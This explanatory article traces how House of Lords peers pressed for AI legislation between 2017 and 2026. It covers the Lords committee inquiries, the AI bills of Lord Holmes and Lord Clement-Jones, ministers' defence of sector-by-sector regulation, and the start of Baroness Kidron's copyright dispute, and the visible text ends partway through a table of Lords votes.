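# The peers behind AI legislation in the House of Lords

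## How peers can change the law, and the Lords inquiries into AI, 2017–2024

The House of Lords is the second chamber of the UK Parliament. Its members, called peers, mostly sit by appointment for life, and none is elected by the public. They revise bills from the elected House of Commons and can propose laws of their own. Since 2017 a small group of peers has used those powers to press for law on artificial intelligence (AI), usually before the government did and often despite its opposition. Successive governments have preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector, rather than pass a general AI law.

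### What a peer can do without government office

A peer who is not a minister can sit on a committee, question ministers, introduce a bill, or try to amend someone else's. Committees take evidence and publish reports. By convention the government replies in writing, and the House usually debates the report, but ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendations. Ministers' answers to questions put their position on the record, which helps peers show later if it has changed.

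A private member's bill, one brought by a member who is not a minister, is in practice the weakest route to a new law, though it looks the most direct. The Lords debates such bills fairly freely, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and private members' bills get only a handful of Fridays there in each session (a parliamentary working period, often about a year). A bill from the Lords also needs a member of the Commons to take it up. If it has not passed by the end of the session, it normally falls and its sponsor has to start again. Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones had to use this route for their AI bills.

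An amendment to a government bill has a much better chance of becoming law, because ministers want the bill and have already found time for it. Any peer can table one, and no single party has a majority in the Lords to vote it down. If the Lords pass the amendment, the Commons must consider it. The minister must then accept it, offer a substitute, or ask the Commons to remove it in a public vote. Each option has a downside for the government, so peers can use an amendment to win a promise from ministers even if it never becomes law.

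In the last stage of a bill, called ping-pong, the text passes between the two Houses until they agree. If each House insists twice on its own position on the same amendment (double insistence), the whole bill normally dies. This is rare because the Lords usually gives way. Most peers accept that an unelected House should not permanently defeat an elected one, and by long convention they do not block what a governing party promised in its manifesto. The Lords also gives way because the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow the Commons to pass most bills that begin there without the Lords' consent, after a delay of about a year. The Commons can also reject a Lords amendment solely on the ground of financial privilege, its right to the final say on public money.

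### The main peers

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the first Lords inquiry into AI while he was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper, and he has since advised the firm on AI policy. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative and former Paralympic swimming champion, sat on the same inquiry. His declared interests included a speaking engagement at Apple, demonstrations of Microsoft products, and a report on distributed ledgers (shared digital records, as used by Bitcoin) that he wrote with support from Barclays and a law firm. Both men's declarations appear in *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

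Baroness Kidron is a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party group. She directed films before founding the children's digital rights charity 5Rights, and has advised Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative and former adviser in Boris Johnson's Downing Street, joined the House in 2023 and took up the law on sexual deepfakes. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative and former Leader of the House, chaired the Communications and Digital Committee. Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher, was Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official, before he became a peer.

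### The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2020

The Lords appointed the thirteen-member committee on 29 June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. It received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of learning software behind most modern AI.

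The committee's April 2018 report was optimistic. It thought Britain could not outspend the United States or China and should make its name in ethical AI instead. The committee considered superintelligent machines but put them aside, writing that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It saw "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can do many different tasks, made that judgement out of date within five years.

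The committee's strictest recommendation was that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if this meant keeping deep neural networks out of some uses for the time being. Members also wanted the competition authority to review large technology companies' control of data, the Law Commission to examine who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and the health service to have a proper framework for sharing patient data. They asked the government to convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on a shared ethical framework for AI. Britain hosted a global summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it was about the safety of the most capable models.

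The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." It said that existing regulators knew their sectors best, and that a new government Office for AI, working with the advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, should look for gaps between them. Several witnesses had argued that one set of rules could not fit everything people call AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that if the law covered only "AI" software, some suppliers would stop using the label. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted an independent oversight body, while the Open Rights Group, another campaign group, feared that a new regulator would overlap with the old ones. The case for a law seems to have suffered most because few witnesses could tell the committee what such a law should contain.

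In place of a law the committee proposed an "AI code" that companies and public bodies would sign up to, built on five principles:

1. AI should serve the common good.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. Everyone should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it.
5. No AI system should ever hold the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

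The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could oversee signatories and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. The scheme was voluntary and this sanction was mild. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, had told the committee that voluntary measures could not work where people did not agree on what was acceptable. The committee wrote that the code could, in time, provide the basis for statutory regulation.

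A special inquiry committee ceases to exist once it has reported, so it could not check what ministers did next. The law firm CMS, in a commentary also called *AI in the UK*, explains that this task fell to the Liaison Committee, which oversees Lords committees. Its follow-up report, "No Room for Complacency", appeared in December 2020. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) lists the report's demands: a Cabinet committee on AI, a five-year strategy, a government Chief Data Officer, and national standards for ethical development and use.

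The position on legislation had barely changed. The Liaison Committee concluded that cross-cutting regulation could not "currently" deal with the challenges of AI, and that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps. CMS remarked that the basis for this conclusion was not entirely clear from the report, which had raised concerns about gaps in the law on facial recognition and social media. Ministers had little reason to disagree with the committee, and in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) they pointed to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations that would look for gaps and consider training. They published a national AI strategy later that year but never agreed to the Cabinet committee.

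### How Clement-Jones came to favour legislation

When the Lords debated the follow-up report on 25 May 2022, its leading author, Clement-Jones, wanted more than it had asked for. He said "some horizontality" was needed, meaning common rules across government, business and society, particularly for accountability and transparency. He wanted regulation to require standards for impact and risk assessment, audit and monitoring. The complaints in his speech, recorded in *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) in Hansard, the official record of debates, may explain why he had changed his mind. The government had published a framework for automated decisions and a transparency standard for algorithms, but he could find no mechanism to make public bodies comply with either, and little in the way of a public register. He said the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself". He also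 expected that British firms would have to meet some of the European Union's rules, because the EU's AI Act would apply beyond its borders.

These are mostly complaints about the state's own use of AI, and they are directly relevant to the voluntary approach of 2018. The principles existed by 2022, but there was no consequence for ignoring them. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the Conservative government, promised a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) and said ministers were considering a set of cross-cutting principles. The White Paper came out in March 2023 and contained such principles, for existing regulators to apply without a new law to enforce them.

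Outside the chamber, Clement-Jones worked through the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which Airmic's *Living with the algorithm* (2024) notes he co-founded and co-chairs. All-party groups are informal and have no power over legislation, but they let members of both Houses meet outside experts and companies. His book, *Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master?*, followed in 2024. Sinclair (2024), in *Book review*, quotes its epigraph, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari: "We should regulate AI before it regulates us." The book's own argument is milder, and Chng (2025), in *Book Review*, describes it as a case for governance that encourages transparency and earns the trust of the people it affects. Queen Mary University of London's *Book celebration* says the book's aims include avoiding "inadequate or ill-considered regulatory approaches" as well as guarding against bias, mass redundancy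 and the unforeseen effects of unregulated AI. Clement-Jones had not turned against the technology, but he no longer believed that codes would be enough.

Holmes also changed his position, so by June 2026 two of the 2018 committee's best-known members no longer supported its central advice. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) rejects a voluntary, "wait and see" approach that covers only some fields, and calls for a cross-cutting AI bill based on principles and outcomes. In a debate he secured that June, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said: "Cross-sectoral regulation will come. The question is simply: when?" (Hansard, 2026).

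### Lord Lisvane's committee and "Proceed with Caution", 2023

A complaint by the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 later led to a separate inquiry. It concerned the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, a weapon could choose and attack its targets without an operator and still not count as autonomous if it could not understand its commander's intent. The committee called the definition out of step with most other governments' and asked for a new one within eight months. The 2020 follow-up repeated the request. In 2022 Clement-Jones told the Lords that NATO had since agreed definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", but that there was still no comprehensive definition of lethal autonomous weapons, despite evidence of their use in Libya.

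At his suggestion the Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, chaired by Lisvane. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones. The ministry's slogan for military AI was "ambitious, safe and responsible", but the committee found that the ministry's aspiration to be responsible had "not lived up to reality". This criticism is harder to dismiss because, as Drone Wars UK noted, the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment.

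The report, published on 1 December 2023, contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, since it is hard to write rules for weapons that have not been defined. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) quotes the committee's call for human control at every stage of a system's life, "from design to deployment". A person who approves a strike at the last second has little control if the design and testing have already settled what the machine will treat as a target. The committee also asked for Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on such weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

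It called for a prohibition on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Lisvane told Army Technology, a trade publication, that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might well feed into political and military decisions. But he objected to handing the decisions themselves over to AI because of the risk of escalation.

Ministers replied in February 2024, and their reply was more agreeable in tone than in substance. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister in the Lords, told peers that April that the government had "concurred" with the advice to proceed with caution, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). But ministers did not adopt a working definition, arguing that a fixed one would soon be out of date. Since 2022 they had had a policy of keeping nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. That policy covers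 who takes the decision, which is narrower than keeping AI out of the whole chain of command and communications. On human control more generally, the government said caution was already part of its approach. Critics told Computer Weekly, for *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, that the reply merely confirmed a course ministers had already chosen. The Labour government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 has since put AI and autonomous systems at the centre of its plans for the armed forces.

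### Baroness Stowell's committee and large language models, 2024

The Communications and Digital Committee is permanent, so it could take up large language models soon after they reached the public. It heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and looked three years ahead. It published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. The committee called the task a "Goldilocks problem" because Parliament might regulate too early, as it did with the 1865 law that made someone walk in front of motor cars with a red flag, or too late, as it did with seatbelts, which were invented in 1885 but became compulsory for drivers only in 1983.

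The committee warned that a few companies might come to dominate the models through which people find information and do business, and might shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. It saw developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, competing with developers of closed models, with each side lobbying for rules that favoured it. Developers of closed models can argue that theirs are safer, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release, while developers of open models can argue that theirs promote competition. Both arguments have some merit, but each also serves the interests of the developers making it. The committee asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to tighten safeguards against outside influence in the science department and the new AI Safety Institute.

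The committee distinguished catastrophic from existential risk. It defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or over £10 billion in damage. A model might cause one by helping someone release a biological or chemical agent, by powering far more destructive cyberattacks, or by failing suddenly inside a system that runs water or electricity. The committee thought such events unlikely within three years but did not rule them out. It was troubled that nobody would see one coming. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs of the kind that exist for pandemics, and the committee wanted the Institute to produce some as an immediate priority. It also said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve", and called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact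 models.

The committee was less concerned about existential risk, meaning a threat to human life across the globe. It judged it "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade, and called wider concerns exaggerated. Its witnesses were more divided. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that they were "a piece of the puzzle" and that they chiefly lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. He could not say with any certainty that giving them this ability would take more than twenty years.

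The three-year forecast was well supported. The ten-year one is harder to defend, because the committee had just found that nobody had warning signs even for the smaller catastrophes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Stowell stressed at the time that Britain should not miss opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks". Companies have since begun selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is much of what Russell said was missing, and peers returned to the question of extinction in later debates. The mandatory tests have still not been introduced, and the Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has no power to compel companies.

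The committee was angriest about copyright. Developers had trained their models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it without permission or payment. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", and that it believed copyright law did not forbid training. Microsoft compared training to reading and learning from a book. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London, answered that people who read for interest are not building a commercial product. Publishers argued that developers had copied their work on a massive scale and needed a licence to do so.

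Ministers would not say which side had the law right and preferred to wait for the courts. A witness from Meta thought that might take a decade or more. The committee saw that the delay would benefit developers, because the disputed practice would become normal in the meantime. Members concluded that it was unfair for technology firms to profit from other people's work without permission or payment. They wanted rightsholders to be able to check whether a developer had used their work, and developers to disclose when their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) were gathering training data. They did not choose between an opt-in and an opt-out system for creators. They said the government should prepare to legislate if talks on a voluntary code had not settled matters by spring 2024.

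The government replied on 2 May 2024 in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, said the government's approach already matched most of the recommendations. CoinGeek, a trade news site, reported criticism that the reply was too weak on copyright and competition. Peers debated the report on 21 November, after a general election, and Lord Vallance answered for the Labour government (Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). The voluntary talks had failed by then, and in 2025 peers returned to the copyright dispute in a series of votes on Kidron's amendments.

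### The request for a regular question slot, October 2026

Nine months passed between that report and its debate, a long time in AI. On 5 October 2026 the Labour peer Lord Nagaraju asked whether the House's procedures could keep up with AI, and whether its Procedure and Privileges Committee would consider piloting a regular question slot on the subject. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, answered on 14 October that the committee had no plans to do so (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that peers could already use topical oral questions, written questions and private notice questions (which deal with urgent matters), and that the Lords could hear repeats of urgent questions from the Commons. The committee remained open to proposals from members.

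## The bills of Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones, 2021–2026

Holmes and Clement-Jones each wrote a private member's bill on AI. Holmes wanted common rules for every business that makes or uses the technology. Clement-Jones wanted to control how the state uses software to decide people's benefits, visas or exam grades. The Lords passed both bills, but the Commons never debated either.

### What Holmes's bill would require

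Holmes introduced his bill on 22 November 2023. The text, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses on five pages. Clause 1 would oblige the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority, which would make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and did so consistently. It would also look for gaps between their responsibilities, review laws such as those on product safety and privacy, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. Its role would be mainly to coordinate, because nothing in the clause would let it overrule a regulator or fine a company.

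The first five principles in clause 2 come from the Conservative government's 2023 White Paper: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. Holmes added that businesses should test AI thoroughly and be open about using it, and that AI should meet the needs of disabled people, older people and people on low incomes. Any burden on business should be proportionate to its benefits. Only the Authority would have a duty under this clause, which is to "have regard to" the principles, meaning to consider them, so a company that ignored them would not be breaking clause 2.

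Under clause 3, the Authority would work with regulators to set up sandboxes, in which firms run small, supervised trials of new products with real customers. Britain had opened one for financial technology in 2016, and Holmes told peers that well over 50 jurisdictions had copied it (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024).

The next two clauses would affect companies most. Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to designate an AI officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use. Holmes said this was a role and need not be a separate person. Anyone training an AI system would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have to give customers clear labelling and health warnings, and businesses would have to let accredited auditors audit them. Clause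 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement.

The bill leaves much to ministers. Regulations could create offences, fees and fines, but the bill sets no amounts and does not specify the Authority's cost or who would pay for it. Most of the duties would begin only when the Secretary of State made regulations, with no deadline for doing so. A later minister could dissolve the Authority after consultation and with the approval of both Houses. Consent to the use of training data could be opt-in or opt-out, which leaves open the main question in the copyright dispute that Kidron took up in 2025.

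The definition of AI is also very wide. It covers technology that lets software take in data, interpret it in a way meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. An email spam filter arguably fits, and clause 4 has no exemption for small firms, so a village shop that uses one might need an AI officer. Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023), a lawyers' commentary, points out that the EU had also struggled to find a lasting definition that was neither too wide nor too narrow. The proportionality principle might have led ministers to exempt small firms, but the bill would not have required this.

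### Two attempts to pass it

Peers debated the bill's general purpose at its second reading on 22 March 2024. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI in the Lords, preferred to try the White Paper's approach first. Peers skipped the committee stage and passed the bill on 10 May. Lord Leong, for the Labour opposition, said there was consensus that some kind of AI regulation was needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024).

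In his closing speech, Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, called it strange that the Bletchley summit had produced only a voluntary code. He predicted that without a British law, firms looking for certainty would follow the EU's AI Act. The bill then went to the Commons, where it fell within weeks because of the general election.

Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, with Labour in government. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* lists no stage after the first reading, which is a formality without debate. The second version fell when the session ended in spring 2026. Holmes does not appear to have brought a third in the 2026–27 session, and has instead used debates and questions to press the government for a bill of its own.

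### Holmes's case for a law

Ministers of both parties have worried that regulation would slow innovation. Holmes told a *Fortune* conference that having to choose between innovation and regulation was "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). He argues that investors and customers hold back when they cannot tell what the rules are. His favourite examples are the financial sandbox and the regulation of telecoms, which he says enabled a successful British industry.

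These examples show that some regulation helps some industries, but not whether his bill would. The duty on every business that uses AI is the hardest part of the bill to defend on these grounds. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, made the best objection in the June 2026 debate, saying that red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts" (Hansard).

Holmes's "8 Realities" report of 2025 tried to show that AI was already harming people. Its cases include scam victims, benefit claimants, jobseekers, teenagers, creative workers and transplant patients, and it matches their problems to clauses of the bill. Some of the matches are loose. For example, Holmes (2025), in *AI Regulation Report 2*, responds to misleading material on social media with clause 1, under which the Authority would monitor how well the regulatory framework was working. Such monitoring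 might eventually lead to a remedy but would not itself be one.

The jobseeker is a better example, and Holmes has returned to it often. Software may reject her application before any person reads it, and she can hardly complain if she never finds out. Holmes says that even if she did find out, there would be no competent regulator to complain to. This is somewhat overstated, since equality and data protection law both apply to hiring, but neither gives her one obvious place to go.

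In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (February 2026), Holmes noted that ministers had indicated they might need targeted laws for frontier AI (the most capable models), copyright, chatbots and supervised testing. He asked why they would legislate piecemeal when one bill could set common principles. He also cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator.

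### Clement-Jones's bill and a council's fraud software

Clement-Jones had started earlier, with narrower proposals. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL]* (2021) would have made public bodies assess the impact of any automated decision system they bought or developed, and would have created a minister for standards in algorithm use. It seems to have got no further than its first reading. In September 2024 he introduced a fuller version, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, modelled on a Canadian government directive.

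He opened the debate of 13 December 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), by listing failures of automated systems. In 2020 an algorithm had estimated grades for cancelled exams, and pupils from poorer areas had lost university places as a result. The Home Office had dropped a visa-sorting tool after a legal challenge over racial bias. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had found that councils had secretly used algorithms to give 540,000 benefit applicants a fraud risk score.

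Suppose a council wants to buy software of this last kind. The program would score each housing benefit claim, and officers would investigate the highest scores before paying. Going by the duties that ministers and peers described in the debates, the council would have to do the following before using it:

1. Complete an algorithmic impact assessment in a set form, covering the software's purpose, its risks and the safeguards. This would have to come before the purchase.
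2. Reject the product if nobody could scrutinise how it worked.
3. Complete a transparency record and train the staff who would use the scores.

Once the software was running, the council would have to:

4. Give notice on a public register that software was helping to make these decisions.
5. Give affected claimants meaningful information about the decision, and a way to seek redress.
6. Check whether the scores were accurate and the data sound, and repeat the assessment when the software changed.

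The bill's coverage of decisions made only partly by software matters because the special safeguards in data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. If a council officer really considers each flagged claim, those safeguards do not apply, however much the score has influenced the officer. Baroness Freeman of Steventon, a crossbencher who had overseen software that predicts cancer outcomes, explained that officials may trust a result too much when they do not know what information the software lacks. A doctor who knows that a tool leaves out a patient's frailty, she said, will adjust for it.

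### The objections, and the bill's fate

Camrose, now speaking for the opposition, said he strongly agreed with the bill's aims but criticised most of its methods. He thought "algorithmic" could describe almost any process, including those that don't involve a computer. He argued that assessing every update was impractical because systems often change daily, and that assessing a product before purchase might discourage pilot projects. He called the bill "very prescriptive" and preferred requiring public bodies to have due regard to the White Paper's five principles.

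The point about updates is a good one, and an amendment limiting reassessment to significant changes would have dealt with it. Nobody tabled any amendments, so the House dispensed with the committee stage in January 2025. At third reading on 7 February the Earl of Effingham, for the Conservatives, repeated Camrose's criticisms almost unchanged. His alternative was also open to the complaint Clement-Jones had made in 2022, that nothing made public bodies comply.

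The Labour peer Lord Knight of Weymouth asked why the bill left out private employers, when they were already using software to hire, manage and fire people. Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho, a crossbencher who chaired the panel designing the government's new digital centre, warned that Canada had found its directive hard to implement and was short of skilled staff. Clement-Jones answered that the directive was perfectly practical.

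Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the Labour minister, had "reservations" about the bill. She pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of their tools. The government had made the standard mandatory for departments as a matter of policy, which she said was easier to test and revise than a law. Clement-Jones counted only nine records published since 2022, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, knew of more than 55 automated systems used by public bodies. Publication then sped up, with 24 more records by February.

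It remained unclear whether councils had to comply with the standard. Jones said that it was mandatory for departments and recommended for the wider public sector. In February Leong, by then a government whip, described the mandate as including local authorities, minutes after Clement-Jones had said it did not cover them. A statutory duty would at least have settled the question.

The Lords passed the bill that day. It appears to have stopped at first reading in the Commons, judging by UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, and it fell when the session ended in 2026.

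### Automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act

While the Lords considered that bill, the government was relaxing the main existing protection, Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation. Article 22 had given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions chiefly for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows such decisions if organisations provide safeguards, but keeps tighter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards must let people learn of the decision, challenge it and have a human intervene.

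Clement-Jones called this a "watering down" and tabled amendments to the data bill that addressed many of the same issues as his own bill. Ministers replied that the new rules required human involvement to be meaningful, so an organisation could not escape the safeguards by having someone rubber-stamp the computer's answer. That requirement makes the law clearer, but it was already in the government's text, so peers cannot take credit for it.

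They won a promise that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would produce a code of conduct on automated decisions in the public and private sectors. They did not get mandatory algorithmic impact assessments, a public register or a ban on systems that nobody can scrutinise. A code can set out good practice for councils, but Clement-Jones had asked for much more.

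### The ministers' case and the missing AI bill

Four successive ministers have defended sector-by-sector regulation in the Lords, and their arguments have changed little. Camrose wanted existing regulators to apply common principles without a new statute. Jones similarly preferred standards for government departments that officials could revise. Lord Vallance of Balham, the Labour science minister, told Holmes in 2025 that the regulators "are the experts", and that a joint forum and a market in tools for checking AI systems would help keep them consistent (Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025)).

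Baroness Lloyd of Effra put the argument most fully in June 2026. She argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, its risks depend on how people use it, and each market's regulator knows that market best. Regulators also have different statutory aims. An energy regulator has to think about decarbonisation, for example, which matters much less to one that licenses medicines. Consistency, she said, was therefore not always "the most appropriate or first-order principle". In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

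The case for leaving most uses of AI with the existing regulators is reasonable, and several peers who want legislation accept much of it. Lord Harper, a Conservative, favoured a short Act requiring those regulators to adopt common principles, without creating a single AI regulator. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, also wanted common principles but would have preferred a single regulator. He listed the problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias and transparency, and said other sectors faced exactly the same ones.

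The case does not explain what happened to Labour's own AI bill. In 2024 the party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Vallance treated these models as an exception to the sectoral approach, and said in April 2025 that they would need "a cross-cutting general piece of work". Holmes kept asking when the bill would be introduced.

| Date | Minister | Answer on the AI bill or its consultation |
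|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Vallance | The government was developing proposals |
| 29 April 2025 | Vallance | A consultation would open later that year |
| 5 June 2025 | Vallance | He hoped it would open before the end of the year |
| 21 July 2025 | Vallance | Parliament would hear more "in due course" |
| 3 September 2025 | Vallance | It would not be September; he could not say more |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd | She could not confirm the timing of any bill |

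The last answer comes from Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the new session, contained no AI bill. It announced a regulating for growth bill with powers to create sandboxes across the economy, similar to clause 3 of Holmes's bill. Clement-Jones feared that ministers could make the suspension of laws permanent after successful trials.

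When Harper asked Lloyd in June why the government had changed its mind, she repeated that AI had many uses and that regulators understood their sectors. That is an argument against a single rulebook, but it does not explain why ministers no longer wanted rules for the companies building the most powerful models, which no sector regulator oversees.

### The sectoral approach under test, July to November 2026

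Peers pressed the government again on 16 July 2026, in an exchange published by UK Parliament. Clement-Jones asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory AI standards, and the minister replied that a "context-specific" approach was right. Holmes said that regulating sector by sector would leave gaps in accountability. The minister answered that the government would always look for gaps and act if needed. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, then asked which body had ultimate responsibility for authorising and regulating AI in autonomous weapons. The minister referred to a Ministry of Defence document whose name she could not recall, and offered to write to him. Ministers should be able to name the responsible body in each field, because the government's approach relies on there being one.

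The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws six members from each House, published a more thorough assessment on 14 September after ten evidence sessions. The committee's peers included the Liberal Democrat Baroness Hamwee, who had worried in the debate on Clement-Jones's bill that human control might amount to a click at the end of the process. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI bill.

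The committee's most damaging criticism was of regulation at the point of use, which puts responsibility on the organisation that deploys a system. That may be a small firm or a council with little idea how the software works. The developer knows more and could prevent more harm, but can pass the liability on. Regulators also have no power to test systems before release or to keep dangerous ones off the market. Better coordination between sector regulators would not fix this, because the missing powers apply before a system is in use.

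The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the proposed law, which would ban some uses of AI outright, require prior approval for others that carry a high risk, and impose duties of care on developers and users. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions. The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, a year after the data Act loosened them, and said that having a "human in the loop" was not enough.

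Its single regulator would set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, which goes well beyond the coordinating role of Holmes's Authority. At least 13 regulators already had some responsibility for AI, and regulators warned the committee in February that statutory powers alone could not address the harms. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that closer cooperation and more money were also needed.

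By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister and given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet. Vallance now chaired an AI taskforce reporting to Burnham. On 12 October Narayan (2026) told MPs in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. Baroness Twycross made the same statement in the Lords. Narayan was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including the reporting of near misses, and peers were already using that bill to seek emergency shutdown powers.

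The government responded to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late. It stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hoped to secure that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. He gave no date for a bill, but he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which the Lords had requested almost six years earlier, and said he would chair it.

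## Baroness Kidron and the dispute over AI and copyright, 2025–2026

The Data (Use and Access) Bill also led to the peers' longest fight with the government over AI. Between January and June 2025, Kidron defeated ministers five times in the Lords over whether AI developers should have to reveal whose work they had used to train their models. The Commons overturned the Lords' vote each time.

### Why copyright owners wanted disclosure

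Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission, and an owner who did not give it can sue. But a novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book has very little evidence, because developers rarely publish lists of what they used and she cannot find her chapters by inspecting the finished model. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbencher, said the government had locked the front door of the creative industries' mansion and left the back door wide open.

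In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. Its preferred option was a new exception that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had opted out. Developers would also have had to be more open about their sources. Copyright owners objected that the opt-out would make them responsible for protecting work that was already theirs. Lord Cashman, a former actor, did not believe that jobbing actors and writers could police the internet to find out who was using their material. Other peers said there was no effective technology for opting out.

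Ministers often pointed out that the data bill would not have changed copyright law. Kidron chose to amend it because it was a government bill about data, it was already before the Lords, and the clerks accepted that her amendments were within its scope.

### Six attempts in five months

Kidron's first version reached a vote on 28 January 2025. It would have applied UK copyright law to crawlers and general-purpose models with links to the UK, wherever the copying took place. Operators would have had to identify their crawlers and disclose the works they had gathered, and the Information Commissioner would have enforced the rules. Holmes supported it, telling peers that the matter was "not complex or controversial". The Lords passed it narrowly, but Labour MPs removed it in the Commons. Ministers replaced it with a promise to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright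 and AI within twelve months.

The bill then went back and forth between the Houses.

| Date (2025) | What the amendment required | Lords vote | Response of the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Compliance with UK copyright law, disclosure of crawlers and works, and a regulator to enforce both | 145–126 | Removed the clauses |
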